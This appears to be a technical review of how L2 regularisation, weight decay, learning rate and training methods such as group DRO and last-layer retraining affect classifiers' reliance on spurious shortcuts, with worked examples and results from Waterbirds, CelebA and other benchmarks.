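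Their trade-off result holds when the core inputs are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1, and n is well above 2d. As λ rises from zero, the loss on test images from the training distribution at first falls, while C rises. The λ with the lowest test loss lies in the range where C is still increasing. Choosing λ by ordinary validation therefore selects a model that uses the spurious feature, because that feature helps on images from the same source.

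"Well above" is a demanding condition. If each core input has a correlation of 0.8 with its spurious counterpart and the label noise has a variance of 0.25, the theorem requires about 140 examples per input, while CIFAR-10 has about 16. The pattern appears in experiments with far fewer examples than the theorem requires, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

One of these experiments uses Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten zeros and ones in which most zeros are blue and most ones are red. Around λ = 0.1, increasing λ lowered test loss but raised C, which did not peak until λ was near 10. On simulated Gaussian data, C peaked near λ = 1. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 boats and trucks, Bombari and Mondelli kept λ at 1 and varied the background. They treated the central 22 × 22 pixels as the core part and added increasing amounts of random noise to the border. As the noise made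 the border less simple, C fell and the ordinary test loss rose.

At very large λ, C falls towards zero even if the classifier still uses the shortcut, because C is a covariance and shrinks when all the outputs shrink. In the two-feature example, C divided by the standard deviation of the output keeps rising with λ, from 0 to 0.14, 0.36 and 0.49. The paper links C to the loss on images whose core and spurious parts are unrelated, but this link assumes outputs of a fixed size. If outputs and labels have variance 1, that loss is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0.27 when C is 0.5.

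Setting λ to zero doesn't solve the problem in a neural network. A two-layer network with more weights than examples had a C well above zero on both image datasets even with almost no penalty. To explain this, the paper analyses a network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. When such a network is very wide, its predictions approach those of ridge regression with a positive penalty, even if the explicit λ is zero. With the common tanh activation function, 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, this built-in penalty is about 0.05.

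### When the unpenalised model is already wrong

In the examples so far, the model without a penalty ignores the spurious feature, so the penalty can only make things worse. A hidden cause can change this. Suppose the label is c + u, where the model cannot observe u, and u has a covariance of 0.3 with s and none with c. Changing s still has no effect on the label, so the causal weights are still 1 and 0, but ridge regression now gives:

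| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio | Distance from the causal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.12 | 0.92 |

The penalty now reduces both the spurious weight and its ratio to the core weight, and a moderate λ brings the model closest to the causal one. Janzing (2019) makes this argument in *Causal Regularization* for inputs and a target that share hidden causes. The ridge penalty can reduce the error these causes introduce even with infinite data, when overfitting is no longer a problem. Cross-validation can't find the right λ for this, because held-out data from the same source contain the same hidden causes. Janzing instead estimates how much distortion the hidden causes produce (the strength of the confounding) and uses that to choose λ.

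*Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning (2022)* shows that causal learning requires a stronger penalty than prediction if the causal effect and the confounding arise independently of each other. But when the causal signal dominates the statistical one, the best penalty for causal learning can be smaller than the best one for prediction, and it can even be negative. Which case applies depends on a property of the hidden cause that may not be possible to determine from the training images.

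### Penalising only the suspect weights

An L2 penalty on all weights treats core features and shortcuts alike. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended? (2025)* examines a more selective penalty on last-layer coefficients, which exempts causal features that the researcher has identified but still applies to shortcuts and unlabelled causal features.

The hidden-cause example shows why this can work. If only s carries a penalty, its weight is

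w_s = g / (1 − r² + λ)

where g is the covariance between the label and the part of s that c doesn't predict. Here g is 0.3, so the spurious weight falls from 0.83 to 0.31 at λ = 0.6 and 0.03 at λ = 10. The core weight meanwhile rises from 0.33 to 0.75 and 0.98. A selective penalty therefore approaches the causal weights, which no uniform penalty does in this example.

On Colored-MNIST, another set of digits with a colour shortcut, L2 reduced reliance on the shortcut for strengths between 0.0001 and 0.1. The method failed in simulations where the shortcut correlated with unlabelled causal features, because the penalty then applied to both. An L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and favours using few features, put all the weight on the shortcut, while L2 spread it over the shortcut and the causal features. Once the correlation between them reached about 0.15, test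 error was higher with L2 than with no penalty. Regularisation also became less effective as the unlabelled features became more strongly correlated with the output.

These failures show that the paper's Proposition 1, which states that L2 regularisation never enlarges the spurious coefficient, is false. If c is an unlabelled causal feature, both weights in the first example are penalised, and the spurious one rises from 0 to 0.25. The proof in the supplement correctly shows that the penalty shrinks the weights along the principal directions of the data, which in this example are the sum and the difference of the two features. But the spurious coefficient combines the components along both directions, so it can grow even when both shrink. L2 does guarantee that the length of the penalised weight vector never increases.

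The mistake matters because a researcher who believed the proposition might apply an L2 penalty to features without knowing which are causal, assuming that the penalty could at worst do nothing. The selective method requires knowing which features are causal, and a researcher who knows this has already done much of the work of finding the shortcut.

### Shortcuts that appear in only a few images

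L2 helps more clearly when the shortcut is rare. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern, such as a small patch in the corner or faint noise over the whole image, to a few training images of one class. They then added the pattern to test images and measured the spurious score, which is the share of those images where the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1 (for datasets with ten classes).

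When the noise pattern was strong, altering one to three images out of 50,000 or more was enough to raise the score substantially. The effect also appeared with natural contexts in NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied contexts. Ten photographs that linked a context such as autumn to one class significantly changed the predictions in five of nine trials.

At a suitable strength, weight decay lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on test images that contained the pattern, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Adding noise to the training images had a similar effect, but limiting the size of the gradients did not help without reducing accuracy on clean images. Some of the fall in the spurious score may reflect lower confidence, since weight decay makes predicted probabilities less extreme. Lower confidence can't explain the gain in accuracy, though, so weight decay must have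 reduced the pattern's influence on decisions, although no strength removed that influence completely.

Yang and colleagues also solve a linear model with squared error. In this model a share γ of the positive examples contains an added pattern p, and no negative example does. The best model scores an input by how well it matches the core pattern, with weight w_c, and the added pattern, with weight w_s. Their solution gives

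w_s / w_c = (γ/2)(σ_c² + λ) / (σ_s² + λ + (γ/2)(1 − γ)‖p‖²)

where σ_c² and σ_s² are the variances of the noise in the core and spurious inputs. A stronger penalty lowers this ratio only if

σ_c² > σ_s² + (γ/2)(1 − γ)‖p‖²

One set of values from their plots is σ_c² = 0.5, σ_s² = 0.1 and ‖p‖² = 5. These give the following ratios:

| λ | Pattern in 1% of positive examples | Pattern in 50% of positive examples |
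|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.0067 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.0052 | 0.24 |

The same penalty cuts relative reliance on the rare pattern to about a quarter but increases it for the common one. With these values, the penalty starts to increase relative reliance when the pattern appears in more than 20% of positive examples. (Above 80% the penalty lowers it again, but the model is meant for rare patterns.) Ridge regression shrinks low-variance directions the most, and a rare pattern adds little variance to the dataset as a whole. However, if the core inputs are less noisy than the spurious ones, a penalty increases relative reliance no matter how rare the pattern is.

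The experiments fit this account, but they provide little evidence about datasets such as Waterbirds, where the shortcut is one of the most common patterns in the training set.

### From squared error to cross-entropy

Much of this theory uses squared error, which penalises a score that overshoots the label, whereas cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger margins.

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses cross-entropy with an L2 penalty for a core feature and a shortcut that are each either +1 or −1. If the core feature always equals the label and the shortcut usually does, this is the dataset of Nagarajan and colleagues with both features on the same scale. The shortcut's weight is then positive but smaller than the core feature's (0 < w_s < w_c) for every penalty strength λ > 0. The classifier therefore correctly labels the examples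 where the shortcut disagrees with the label, but with a smaller margin than the rest, so additional noise at test time could still cause errors.

The result changes when the core feature is also imperfect. Suppose it agrees with the label on 77.5% of training examples and the shortcut on 90%, with independent errors. Li proves that w_s is then larger than w_c for every λ > 0, so the classifier follows the shortcut on every example. The ratio w_s/w_c is 1.78 without a penalty and approaches 1.45 as λ grows. The penalty therefore reduces relative reliance on the shortcut, as in the hidden-cause example, but doesn't change any predictions.

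Whether this causes failure depends on the test images. If the shortcut agrees with the label on 85% of them, the classifier gets 15% wrong, compared with 22.5% if it used the core feature alone. If the shortcut agrees on only 35%, the classifier gets 65% wrong.

A stronger penalty also made a small neural network trained with cross-entropy rely more on a shortcut. Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, trained two-layer networks to distinguish the handwritten digit 0 from 1 and 2, with extra inputs carrying a shortcut that agreed with the label 95% of the time. Under SGD, strengthening the L2 penalty lowered accuracy to well below chance when the shortcut was reversed. At a training loss of 0.10, accuracy was 46.9% with the shortcut reversed but still 98.2% with it removed.

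Weight decay under AdamW behaved differently from an L2 penalty under SGD. Ortega wrote the shortcut on either 4 or 196 inputs, with the same overall strength. The number of inputs makes no difference under SGD, because the L2 penalty depends only on the total squared size of the weights. AdamW's weight decay acts more like a limit on the size of each weight. If no weight can exceed B, a hidden unit's response to the shortcut is at most 2B when the shortcut occupies 4 inputs, but can reach 14B when it occupies 196.

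| Training method | Shortcut on 4 inputs | Shortcut on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |

Weight decay lowered AdamW's accuracy with the shortcut reversed, and did so far more when the shortcut was spread out. AdamW's advantage on the concentrated shortcut therefore doesn't mean that its decay helped. At a training loss of 0.10, AdamW without decay reached 96.2% with the shortcut concentrated in 4 inputs and 95.7% with it spread over 196. With a decay coefficient of 20, it reached 75.0% and 31.9% at the same loss.

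The coefficient of 20 is much larger than the values in robustness papers, and the networks had only 64 hidden units. The shortcut also had its own inputs, whereas a photograph's background passes through many layers that mix it with the object. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing that weight decay and an L2 penalty can act differently on shortcuts than for estimating the size of the effect in a ResNet50.

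### Conditions for each outcome

For two features with equal variance, a single formula covers both the harmful and the helpful cases of ridge regression. Let a be the covariance of the label with the core feature and b its covariance with the spurious one. Then

w_s / w_c = ((1 + λ)b − ra) / ((1 + λ)a − rb)

If r, a, b and the core weight are all positive, this ratio rises with λ when a > b and falls when b > a. In both cases it moves towards b/a without crossing 1. The penalty thus makes the weights of correlated features more equal but never changes which is larger. Li proves that under cross-entropy, too, the penalty never changes which weight is larger.

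The spurious weight itself grows with λ as long as w_s/w_c is below r/(1 + λ). This is usually the case when the model starts with little spurious weight and the two features are strongly correlated. If a hidden cause has already given the spurious feature a large weight, increasing λ shrinks that weight.

Differences in variance between features can outweigh these effects. A rare or faint shortcut contributes little variance, so the penalty suppresses it first. A shortcut that is common and varies strongly across the dataset loses less weight than a subtle core feature. Many photo backgrounds are shortcuts of this second kind, so an L2 penalty on all the weights is unlikely to remove them.

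## Weight decay on groups where the shortcut fails

Experiments on real networks give apparently conflicting results on whether a stronger L2 penalty reduces reliance on a shortcut. In one study, a much stronger penalty cut ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. In another, ERM with tuned weight decay reached 85.5% on the same dataset. The studies differ in how they set the learning rate and batch size and how they chose which network to keep, and these choices matter at least as much as the penalty.

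### A much stronger penalty

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, using SGD with momentum 0.9, batches of 128, a constant learning rate and no data augmentation. They trained with ERM and with group DRO, at the usual L2 penalty of λ = 0.0001 and at a much larger one. The larger penalty was 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, where 0.1 was enough to control overfitting.

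Group DRO keeps a weight for each group. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by exp(η_q × the group's loss), where η_q is a step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. It scales each image's gradient in proportion to the weight of the image's group. If four groups start with equal weights of 25%, the step size is 0.1, and the loss stays at 2.0 in one group and 0.1 in the others, the high-loss group has 69% of the weight after ten updates.

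These are the accuracies on the worst group:

| Dataset | Method | λ | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 0.0001 | 100.0% | 60.0% | 40.0 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 1 | 35.7% | 21.3% | 14.4 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 0.0001 | 100.0% | 76.9% | 23.1 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 1 | 97.5% | 84.6% | 12.9 |
| CelebA | ERM | 0.0001 | 99.9% | 41.1% | 58.8 |
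| CelebA | ERM | 0.1 | 40.4% | 37.8% | 2.6 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 0.0001 | 100.0% | 41.1% | 58.9 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 0.1 | 93.4% | 86.7% | 6.7 |

At the usual λ, cross-entropy training and group DRO both fit almost every training image. A network with almost no loss on any image has almost no loss on any group, so it is close to optimal for both objectives. The two methods have the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues describe them as performing similarly on Waterbirds too, but group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 17 points higher there, perhaps because the group weights influence training before the loss gets close to zero.

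The strong penalty stops the networks from memorising every exception, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrows in all four comparisons. Test accuracy on a group then depends mainly on how well the network fits that group in training. Under ERM, errors on a small group have little effect on the average. The Waterbirds network misclassifies 36 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, which lowers its average training accuracy by only 0.75 points. On CelebA, errors on about 830 of the 1,387 blond men lower it by half a point. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, so a low average loss cannot offset a high loss on a small group.

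The strong penalty clearly harms ERM only on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy falls by 38.7 points and the sampling error is about two points. On CelebA it falls by 3.3 points, which is within the sampling error of nearly four points, because the worst group, blond men, has only about 180 test images. Average test accuracy on CelebA rises from 94.8% to 95.8%, so a researcher who tuned λ by average accuracy would have chosen the strong penalty, with a network that misclassifies more than six in ten blond men.

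Very short training had a similar effect to a strong penalty. After one epoch at the usual λ, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, while group DRO's was 86.0% and 88.3%.

Even with the strong penalty, group DRO overfitted small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so training concentrates more on the small group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

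Group DRO also worked with imprecise group labels. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty.

### The learning rate changed too

Sagawa and colleagues did not vary λ alone. For each λ they used the highest learning rate at which training was stable, so the strong penalty came with a lower rate:

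| Dataset | λ | Learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Waterbirds | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| CelebA | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |

λ rose by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds and 1,000 on CelebA, but the product, which sets the shrinkage per step, rose by a factor of 100 on both.

The products also show how weak the usual penalty is in fine-tuning. Training on Waterbirds for 300 passes takes about 11,400 steps, and momentum of 0.9 multiplies each gradient's total effect by about ten. Over that run, a weight with no cross-entropy gradient would shrink by about 2% at λ = 0.0001 and about 90% at λ = 1. Over 50 passes on CelebA, it would shrink by about 1% under the standard penalty and 72% under the strong one. The "standard" baseline is therefore close to having no penalty, and the comparison with the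 strong penalty also reflects a learning rate 10 or 100 times lower.

### Tuned ERM

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues searched much more widely for good ERM settings. They drew 50 random combinations of learning rate (0.00001 to 0.001), weight decay (0.0001 to 1) and batch size (2 to 128), and ran each combination five times. They trained for up to 360 passes through the training data on Waterbirds and 60 on CelebA, and kept the combination and the pass with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. On test images, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA.

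A strong penalty clearly worked best on CelebA, where the five best ERM settings all had a weight decay of 0.1 and a batch size of 128. On Waterbirds the best setting had a weight decay of 0.001, but weight decay varied widely among the top five, so the penalty's strength seems to have mattered less.

Sagawa and colleagues also searched over three values of λ on each dataset, keeping the λ and the pass with the best worst-group validation accuracy. ERM then reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, only 4 and 7 points above the standard runs. Selecting λ and the pass this way therefore explains a small part of the difference between the studies, at least within a narrow set of candidates, and it matters more when the candidates differ more.

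The learning rate is the most likely explanation on CelebA. The best ERM setting of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had the same penalty coefficient and batch size as the strong-penalty run that reached 37.8%, but its learning rate was ten times higher. However, the appendix to the 2019 study can be read to mean that the search also used this higher rate at λ = 0.1. If it did, the learning rate can't explain why that search found nothing above 47.8%.

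On Waterbirds, the batch size changed most. The best setting had a batch size of 4, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.001. The product of learning rate and weight decay is the same as in the standard run of Sagawa and colleagues, but the network took about 27 times as many steps to reach its best epoch, so weight decay shrank the weights much more in total. Gradients from batches of four images are also much noisier. Nobody has separated these effects by varying one setting at a time.

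Early stopping here means keeping the best pass, which came on average at pass 257 of 360 on Waterbirds and pass 40 of 60 on CelebA. Training for a single pass, as in the 2019 experiment, would have been a poor choice for ERM.

### What group labels are worth in validation

Tuned ERM trains without group labels but uses them to choose a network. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose by average validation accuracy instead, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 73.5% to 57.9%. When they kept the group labels but allowed only weakly regularised networks, it fell from 73.5% to 64.1%.

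Both figures are averages over four datasets, two of which are text datasets, MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) and CivilComments (online comments), so they are not estimates for images. The restriction to weak regularisation both fixed weight decay at 0.0001 and removed early stopping. ERM's best weight decay on both text datasets was already 0.0001, so any loss there must come from removing early stopping. On CelebA the best weight decay was a thousand times larger, so part of the loss there probably comes from weakening the penalty.

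The same study tested simple ways of balancing the data. Subsampling discards images until all classes or all groups are the same size, while reweighting draws images from small classes or groups more often. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over five runs, and the best weight decay for each method.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Best decay | Waterbirds | Best decay |
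|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 0.1 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 0.01 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 0.01 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 0.01 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 0.1 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 0.01 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 0.1 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 1 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 0.0001 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 1 |

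Group subsampling did best on Waterbirds, although it leaves only 224 training images. It also depended least on regularisation. With only weak regularisation, its average over the four datasets fell by 1.5 points, compared with 12 for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO. This fits the theory of the max-margin limit, in which removing examples can change the classifier but reweighting them does not. Group DRO's best decay on CelebA was only 0.0001, but training stopped after about 15 passes through the data, so early stopping can apparently replace the strong penalty.

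Tuning the baseline also changes how large the gains from other methods appear. In the search by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO beat ERM by 27.7 points on Waterbirds and 41.1 on CelebA. In the wider search, it beat ERM by 1.6 and 7.2 points.

### A sweep on CelebA

Puli and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with each combination of two learning rates (0.0001 and 0.00001) and four weight decay values from 0.0001 to 0.1. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points across the eight settings and exceeded 60% in only two of them. They used Adam, so the best weight decay value may not carry over to SGD.

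Group labels in validation mattered a lot on CelebA. The ERM network selected with them averaged 72.8%. Puli and colleagues also selected by class-balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes and needs no group labels. The average then fell to 57.5%, whereas on Waterbirds it fell only from 70.8% to 69.1%. The CelebA result is unstable, however, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points over two runs, which means the runs differed by at least 13 points.

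All three studies tuned ERM by worst-group validation accuracy, with different numbers of settings:

| Study | Settings per dataset | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 3 | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Puli and colleagues | 8 | 70.8% | 72.8% |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 50 | 85.5% | 79.7% |

ERM did better in the studies that tried more settings. The studies also differ in optimiser, batch size and length of training, so the number of settings is not the only cause. A new method could look like a large improvement or none, depending on which of these baselines it was compared with.

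Puli and colleagues think the settings matter because a high learning rate and strong weight decay together make training unstable, which keeps the margins from growing without limit. Their best CelebA network, from pass 13, had a loss of about 0.4 both on images where the shortcut works and on those where it fails. That loss corresponds to a probability of 0.67 for the correct class, so the network was not very confident about either kind of image. In a run with a lower learning rate, the loss was clearly higher where the shortcut fails. Their margin-control losses, which penalise large margins directly, are designed to produce a pattern like the best network's, and they kept worst-group accuracy above 70% at all eight settings.

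We would expect equal losses from any network that relies less on the shortcut, whatever the reason, so the loss curves can't show that controlled margins were the cause. The comparison is also between two combinations of learning rate and weight decay, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

CelebA has label errors that limit how high any method can score. Puli and colleagues trained a network on a balanced subset, in which gender does not predict hair colour, and the network reached 89% worst-group accuracy. Many of its apparent mistakes were on images of blond people labelled "not blond". The best group DRO result on CelebA, 88.9%, may therefore be close to the highest achievable.

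### Large learning rates

Changing the learning rate can reduce shortcut use even without an L2 penalty. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on three artificial datasets, each with a simple shortcut that fails on a few training images. The shortcut is the digit's colour in Colored MNIST, a digit shown with a CIFAR-10 picture in MNIST-CIFAR, and a bright digit beside a dimmer one in Double MNIST. They varied the learning rate, the L2 penalty, or the L2 penalty at a high learning rate, and measured accuracy on test images where the shortcut is unrelated to the label. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each case.

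| Dataset | Learning rate alone | L2 penalty alone | L2 penalty at a high learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.3–92.2% | 71.7–89.7% | 92.2–94.3% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 24.3–47.5% | 24.2–47.1% | 46.9–48.3% |
| Double MNIST | 88.1–96.4% | 86.8–97.1% | 96.7–97.8% |

The best L2 penalty did about as well as the best learning rate, a much better result than the penalty had on Waterbirds. But combining them gained only one or two points over the best learning rate alone. The two settings probably have largely the same effect, since a penalty raises the effective learning rate of layers with batch normalisation. Changing the batch size or the momentum produced similar ranges of results.

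The choice of learning rate also mattered more in larger networks. On Colored MNIST, it changed accuracy by about 3 points in a small fully connected network, 23 in a ResNet18 and 31 in a ResNet50, so a bad choice is a bigger risk for the large networks that robustness papers use. The effect may be smaller on real photographs. For a Swin Transformer fine-tuned on CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% over learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴. Even the best of these results is far below the 79.7% of tuned ERM.

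Barsbey and colleagues propose that a large learning rate works by making the network overconfident early on. A network usually learns the shortcut first, so it misclassifies the exceptions, the images where the shortcut fails. A large learning rate makes the scores grow quickly, so the network makes these errors confidently and their loss becomes very high. Suppose 5% of the images are exceptions, and the margin is +1 on ordinary images and −1 on exceptions. The losses are 0.31 and 1.31, and the exceptions contribute 18% of the total. If all scores grow fivefold, the losses become 0.007 and 5.007, and the exceptions contribute 98%. Training then works almost entirely on the exceptions, as if they had been given extra weight. In support of this, the networks in which exceptions reached the largest share of a batch's loss during training also had the highest final accuracy.

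Puli and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation, in which the right settings keep margins small. Barsbey and colleagues tested that explanation by measuring the ratio of the average loss on ordinary images to the average loss on exceptions. If a large learning rate evened out the margins, this ratio should have been closer to one. It was further away, at 0.0034 instead of 0.0039 on Colored MNIST and 0.0000074 instead of 0.0095 on Double MNIST.

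The test is evidence against controlled margins as an explanation for the effect of learning rates alone. It is weaker evidence about weight decay, because these networks had no L2 penalty and trained until they fitted every image. The CelebA network of Puli and colleagues had weight decay and came from a pass where the loss was still 0.4. Under the overconfidence account, weight decay should weaken the effect because it limits the growth of the scores, but adding a penalty at a high learning rate raised accuracy slightly. Fast growth may help early in training and limiting it may help later, but neither study tests this.

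### A grid where the effect changes sign

The clearest evidence that weight decay and the learning rate interact comes from *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, November 2026), which crossed learning rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001 with weight decay values of 0, 0.001 and 0.1. The results are averages over four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, NICO++ and MetaShift, another collection of objects in varied contexts. A frozen network divides each image into seven regions and represents each as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only a small classifier on top. Weight decay can therefore change only how the classifier uses these numbers, not what the network extracts from the image.

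For group DRO, the effect of weight decay on worst-group accuracy depended on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 53.4% | 58.2% | +4.8 |
| 0.001 | 58.3% | 49.3% | −9.0 |

A researcher who tested only one of these learning rates would have firmly concluded that weight decay helps or that it hurts, depending on the rate. The gain at the lower rate is uncertain because the three runs without decay had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The loss at the higher rate is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

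At the higher learning rate, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a classifier to be optimal in several environments at once, improved instead. It rose from 51.1% to 60.5% at 0.001, while its average accuracy stayed at about 72%. Tuning by average accuracy would have missed this gain almost entirely. Feng and colleagues chose networks by class-balanced accuracy plus F1 (a score that combines precision and recall), not worst-group accuracy.

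The grid does not include plain cross-entropy (ERM). The nearest method is Rank2Replace itself, which trains with class-balanced cross-entropy but replaces the less relevant regions of an image with regions from other images. A weight decay of 0.1 lowered worst-group accuracy at all three learning rates for both Rank2Replace and last-layer retraining. Without a grid for ERM, there is no reason to assume that ERM's best weight decay matches that of group DRO or IRM, or that it stays the same when the learning rate changes.

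### How to run the baseline fairly

A fair ERM baseline should vary the learning rate and weight decay independently. For fine-tuning with SGD, learning rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001 and decay values of 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 give 18 settings. Adding two batch sizes, such as 4 and 128, makes 36, which is still fewer than Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used. If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, the grid should be larger. None of the three ERM searches on Waterbirds and CelebA includes zero decay, so their results can't be used to measure the penalty's effect. The new method should be tuned over the same number of settings as the baseline, counting those that vary its own hyperparameters.

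Every method should use the same model-selection rule, and reporting results under two rules is useful. Selecting by worst-group validation accuracy shows how well ERM can perform when group labels are available. Selecting by class-balanced validation accuracy shows how well it performs without them, which is the relevant comparison for a method that claims not to need group labels. A method that uses labelled validation images only for selection should also be compared with one that trains on them, such as last-layer retraining.

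The validation set must contain enough images of the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues split each class in the Waterbirds validation set evenly between backgrounds, so about 140 of its roughly 1,200 images show waterbirds on land. If the set had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain about 14 such images, and at 60% accuracy the sampling error would be 13 percentage points instead of 4. A choice between dozens of settings based on 14 images would depend mostly on luck. Most real datasets lack a balanced validation set, so published baselines probably overstate how well ERM would do in practice.

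Two runs per setting may be enough for the search, but not for the final result. The chosen setting needs new runs with different random seeds, because the best of many settings is usually ahead partly by chance. On CelebA, tuned ERM has a standard deviation of 3.7 points. If two methods both varied this much and had five runs each, they would have to differ by almost 5 points for the gap to be convincing. Detecting a gap of 3 points would take about 12 runs each. More runs don't reduce the error from having only about 180 blond men in the test set.

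A useful report would give:

- the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of steps, and whether the software applies an L2 penalty or separate weight decay;
- training and test accuracy for every group, along with the average;
- results with no weight decay, with the default of 0.0001 and with the best value, each at its own best learning rate;
- accuracy at the selected pass and at the last one;
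- the whole grid, so that readers can see whether the best setting is typical or an isolated peak.

Few papers report training accuracy for each group, although it is easy to do. These figures show whether a network memorised the rare images but failed to generalise, or never fitted them at all. Stronger regularisation might help in the first case, while the second needs a weaker penalty or a loss that gives the rare group more weight.

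## Training changes that reduce shortcut use further

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may never have learned to recognise the birds, or it may compute features that identify them but give those features too little weight in its final layer. Weight decay usually acts on every layer, so a change in worst-group accuracy doesn't show which problem weight decay affected. Knowing which problem the network has helps in choosing what to try next, because reweighting existing features takes much less compute than learning new ones.

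### Refitting the last layer

Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting (DFR), separates the two cases:

1. Train the network as usual, then discard its final linear layer.
2. Run held-out images through the remaining layers and record the resulting features, which are 2,048 numbers per image in a ResNet50.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to these features, using the same number of images from every group so that the background no longer predicts the class.

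If the new classifier does well on waterbirds on land, the network had already learned the core feature. The method needs group labels for only a small set of images. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a balanced sample contains at most 532 images.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* uses DFR, which refits the last layer, to study weight decay in ResNet50 networks that start from ImageNet weights. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about 5 points below the best setting, and the highest afterwards. On Waterbirds, it was also less accurate than the best setting before refitting but came close to it afterwards. Weight decay therefore mostly changed how much the classifier relied on each feature and had little effect on which features the network learned.

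The sweep stopped at 0.01. At the start of training, this shrank the weights about three times as much per step as the coefficient of 1 that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, because the learning rate was 300 times higher. Strong decay can also damage the features. In the same study, raising it from 0 to 10 for BERT, a text network, lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, measured after refitting, from 73.8% to 39.9%.

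FMoW was the only image dataset where some weight decay seemed to improve the features. Its task is to identify the land use or building type in a satellite image, and its groups are world regions. Africa and Oceania each supply only about 2% of the training images, so poor accuracy on them may come from ordinary overfitting to a small sample, which weight decay can reduce, rather than from a shortcut that fails in those regions.

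The study also compared ERM with group DRO before and after refitting. These are the worst-group accuracies, with early stopping for group DRO:

| Dataset | Method | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.9% | 91.1% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | ERM | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| FMoW | ERM | 31.4% | 41.6% |
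| FMoW | Group DRO | 33.1% | 42.5% |

Refitting removes 71% of ERM's worst-group error on Waterbirds and 81% on CelebA, but only 15% on FMoW. Much of the remaining CelebA error may come from wrong labels, since the network that Puli and colleagues trained on balanced data also reached only 89%. Part of the small FMoW gain comes from the new layer adapting to change over time, because the refitting images, like the test images, date from later years than the training images.

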